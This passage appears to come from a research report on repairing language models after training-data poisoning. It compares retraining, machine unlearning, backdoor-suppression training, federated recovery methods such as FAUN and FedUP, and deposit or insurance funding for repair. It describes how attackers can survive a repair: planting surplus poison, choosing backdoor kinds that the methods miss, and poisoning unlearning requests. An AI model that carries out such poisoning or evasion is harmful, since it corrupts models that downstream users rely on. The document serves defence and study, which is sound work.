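Retraining fails if the organisers have found only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the remaining examples teach the new model the same trigger. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents to create a gibberish backdoor like that of Souly and colleagues. If the organisers find and remove half, the other 250 are enough to recreate the backdoor. They must find 80% to get down to 100, the number that had no effect. An attacker who expects a search can send more documents than necessary.

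The organisers can be more cautious and remove everything from any account they suspect. That is reasonable when honest data is plentiful, and unlike slashing, it doesn't take contributors' money. But it removes the contributions of people with unusual data more often than other people's, for the same reasons that detectors flag them.

In federated learning, the organisers don't have the data, so retraining requires the honest participants to do all their work again. Some will have left, taking their data with them.

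### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples, using much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely in response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. If it worked on poisoned data, organisers could slash a contributor's deposit and then remove that contributor's influence from the model.

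In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The conditions were favourable, because each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. None of the methods matched retraining across the different attacks.

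The results for general damage were the most encouraging. In one test, 2.5% of the classifier's training images were poisoned to lower its accuracy.

| What the researchers did | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Continued training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new copy of the model to imitate the old one except on the poisoned images | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
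| Retrained the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned images | 10.0% |
| Retrained the whole model | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent left the model no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. But continued training usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images, even though the model's accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent reduced that kind of poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. So an organiser who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't know which method to choose.

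Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that poisoned examples move a model's parameters much further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't bring them back. The other is that poison can move parameters in directions that training on clean data doesn't affect. For example, if a model has two parameters and clean data affects only the first, poison that moves the second from 0 to 0.5 will leave it at 0.5 however long the model then trains on clean data. The researchers found support for both explanations in simple regression models, where they could calculate the ideal solution exactly, but large language models may behave differently.

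Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that the usual test of unlearning, which measures whether someone can still tell that an example was in the training set, can give false reassurance. Most of the methods did well on it. The researchers then added faint random noise to some training examples, kept a record of it, and checked whether the model's responses still correlated with that noise after unlearning. They did for every method. Organisers could check their own repairs the same way, by planting marked examples in the training data beforehand.

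Later comparisons have not changed this conclusion much. *MUBox* (2025) evaluated unlearning methods on an image classifier, again assuming that the organisers had identified the poison. The results varied greatly with the type and scale of the attack. One method lost accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* defines the more realistic problem of removing poison when organisers have found only part of it. Schoepf and Foster's method reduces the weights that matter most to the known poisoned examples, in the hope that the undiscovered ones depend on the same weights. It lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. The approach suits poison that shares one trigger. If an attacker plants two unrelated backdoors and organisers find examples of only one, the other could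 survive.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a possible way to repair a model without identifying any poison. They worked with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors produced a fixed sentence, and the others switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, or changed it to capitals or lower case.

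To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The text after the trigger continued normally, so the model learned to ignore it. This often suppressed other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also disabled the French one. Training for the same time on text without triggers had no effect.

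Organisers could therefore plant a harmless backdoor during training and remove it before release, which might also remove an attacker's. They would know their own trigger, so they would not need a detector or a list of suspects. *BackFlush* (2026) develops a related method, which trains a suspect model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. *BackFlush* first tried gradient ascent to unlearn the data, but abandoned it because it damaged the model too widely.

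The method's main weakness is the two fixed-sentence backdoors, which almost always kept working after backdoors of other kinds were removed. Removing one of the two didn't reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on different or sturdier parts of the model. The command that Hu and colleagues taught their agents to run is also close to a fixed string, so it may be just as hard to remove, though nobody seems to have tested this. Bouger and colleagues also planted most of the backdoors themselves, in the same short period of training and with triggers of the same form, so the backdoors may be more alike than an attacker's would be. An attacker who knows about the method can choose a kind of backdoor that it tends to miss.

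Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes attacks that poison the list of examples a model is supposed to forget. The model appears to forget them but reproduces the material when a trigger is present. Organisers who run unlearning whenever a contributor asks or an accusation succeeds have to examine those requests as carefully as contributions.

### Subtracting one participant's influence

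In federated learning, organisers may have a record of every update a malicious participant sent. Subtracting those updates from the model does not restore it to what it would have been without them, because honest participants computed their later updates from the poisoned model.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0, and in each round the honest participants together move it halfway towards its ideal value of 1. An attacker takes part only in the first round and contributes −0.40.

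| | With the attacker | Without the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 |

Removing the attacker's −0.40 after round 2 gives 0.95, not 0.75. The honest participants had already corrected half of the damage, so the subtraction overcorrects by that amount. Over thousands of rounds and billions of parameters, such errors could ruin the model.

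Federated recovery methods are designed to avoid retraining from scratch. FedRecover uses stored updates to estimate what the honest participants would have sent if the attacker had never taken part. FedEraser replays the training with the honest participants, taking the direction of each step from their new updates and its size from the stored ones. Crab repeats only selected rounds with selected participants.

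*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these three with its own method, FAUN. In FAUN, the server averages each malicious participant's last ten updates to estimate the direction of the harm. It then uses a small clean dataset to adjust the estimate towards the worst possible effect, and subtracts the result from the model. It repeats this for ten rounds while honest participants continue training, which corrects some of the error in the subtraction. The honest participants then train alone for another 40 rounds.

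In the main test, six of 20 participants had planted a backdoor in a model that recognises handwritten digits. The original training took 200 rounds.

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
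| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |

All the methods removed the backdoor, but FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than retraining and produced less accurate models. FAUN took less than a third of the time and reduced the attack success rate from 88.2% to 1.3% on colour photographs and from 44.2% to 2.7% on news articles.

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) needs even less stored data. The server compares the latest updates from honest and malicious participants, zeroes the large weights on which the two groups differ most, and lets the honest participants train for a few more rounds. When just under half of the participants were malicious, this lowered the model's accuracy on the attackers' data to the level of a retrained model. *FedUP* avoids long records partly because a hacker who broke into the server could use old updates to reconstruct participants' private data. It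 also limits how often the repair can run, since attackers might otherwise trigger it repeatedly to stop the model from improving.

These results are much better than those for unlearning in general, but both studies assume that the server already knows exactly who the attackers are. FAUN and FedUP also rely on the attackers' most recent updates, so they suit an attack that is still under way when someone detects it. An attacker who planted a backdoor in one round and left months ago provides no recent updates. Where secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server cannot compare them. Zhao and colleagues used small models, and it is unclear whether the method would work on a large language model.

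### What forfeited deposits could pay for

If repair is possible but expensive, forfeited deposits might at least pay for it. Under the same assumptions as before, repeating all 5,500 rounds of Covenant-72B would cost about $1.2 million.

Covenant-72B required no deposits, but Bittensor's default limits would allow a deposit of up to 95 TAO, worth about $28,500 at the price in April 2026. Seizing that amount from one attacker would cover 2.4% of the cost of retraining. To pay for all of it, the organisers would need to catch 41 attackers, and the run had at least 70 participants.

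The same deposit would pay for about 134 rounds. So if organisers identified the attacker within two days of the first poisoned update, the deposit could cover the cost of going back and repeating the work. After a week it would cover about a quarter. (Organisers would first have to change Bittensor's rules, which only freeze such deposits.)

For crowdsourced documents, whether forfeited deposits can cover the repair depends on how much training the organisers have to repeat. An attacker who sends 250 documents with a $1 deposit on each forfeits at most $250. That could be enough to repeat a small fine-tuning run, since Paxton-Fear spent less than $100 on altering a finished model. In a run like Covenant-72B, it would pay for about one round. With the $4,000 deposit per document considered earlier, the attacker would forfeit $1 million, close to the cost of retraining. But deposits of that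 size would cost honest contributors about $38 million in lost interest, more than 30 times the cost of retraining.

A repair fund also weakens the penalty. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a blockchain design unrelated to AI training, recommends burning slashed money. Its guarantees against a cartel are weaker if the money goes to a common treasury or to other participants, because members of the cartel may get some of it back. Organisers who receive forfeited deposits also have a reason to find people guilty, a problem Dickens and colleagues described for employers. If deposits are in the platform's own token, news of the poisoning may reduce the fund's value just when the organisers need it.

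Organisers could instead give the money to people the attack has harmed. If a backdoor had helped someone steal $1 million from users, a deposit of $28,500 would cover less than three cents of each dollar stolen. Victims of a dormant backdoor will often come forward after the organisers have returned the deposit, leaving nothing to share. Compensating honest contributors for work lost in a rollback is easier, because the organisers know who they are and how many rounds they lose.

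Insurance would cover more cases. Suppose organisers expect one run in twenty to need complete retraining. Setting aside $60,000 per run, or about $860 from each of 70 participants, would cover the average cost. This money would be available even if nobody identified the attacker. But participants wouldn't get it back, whereas locking up a $28,500 deposit for the 76 days of training would cost them only about $300 in interest at 5% a year. An insurance fee also wouldn't deter attackers, who would pay the same as everyone else. And an insurer would need to know roughly how often poisoning happens, which nobody can estimate well while most backdoors are so hard to find.

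### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace a poisoned version for all its users at once. Organisers who publish a model's parameters can't do this, because each downloaded copy works without any connection to them. They can publish a repaired version and a warning, but each old copy stays poisoned until its owner replaces it, and the organisers may not know who the owners are.

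Other developers also build new models from the published one. For example, 1Covenant's *Covenant-72B-Chat* is a version of Covenant-72B fine-tuned to answer questions. Zhan and colleagues mention a commercial case, in which the company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model. Neither model is known to contain a backdoor. But if an open model does contain one, part of the backdoor may survive fine-tuning in every model built from that model, as happened in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. The developers of those models would have to repeat their work on a repaired version, and users may not know which model theirs came from.
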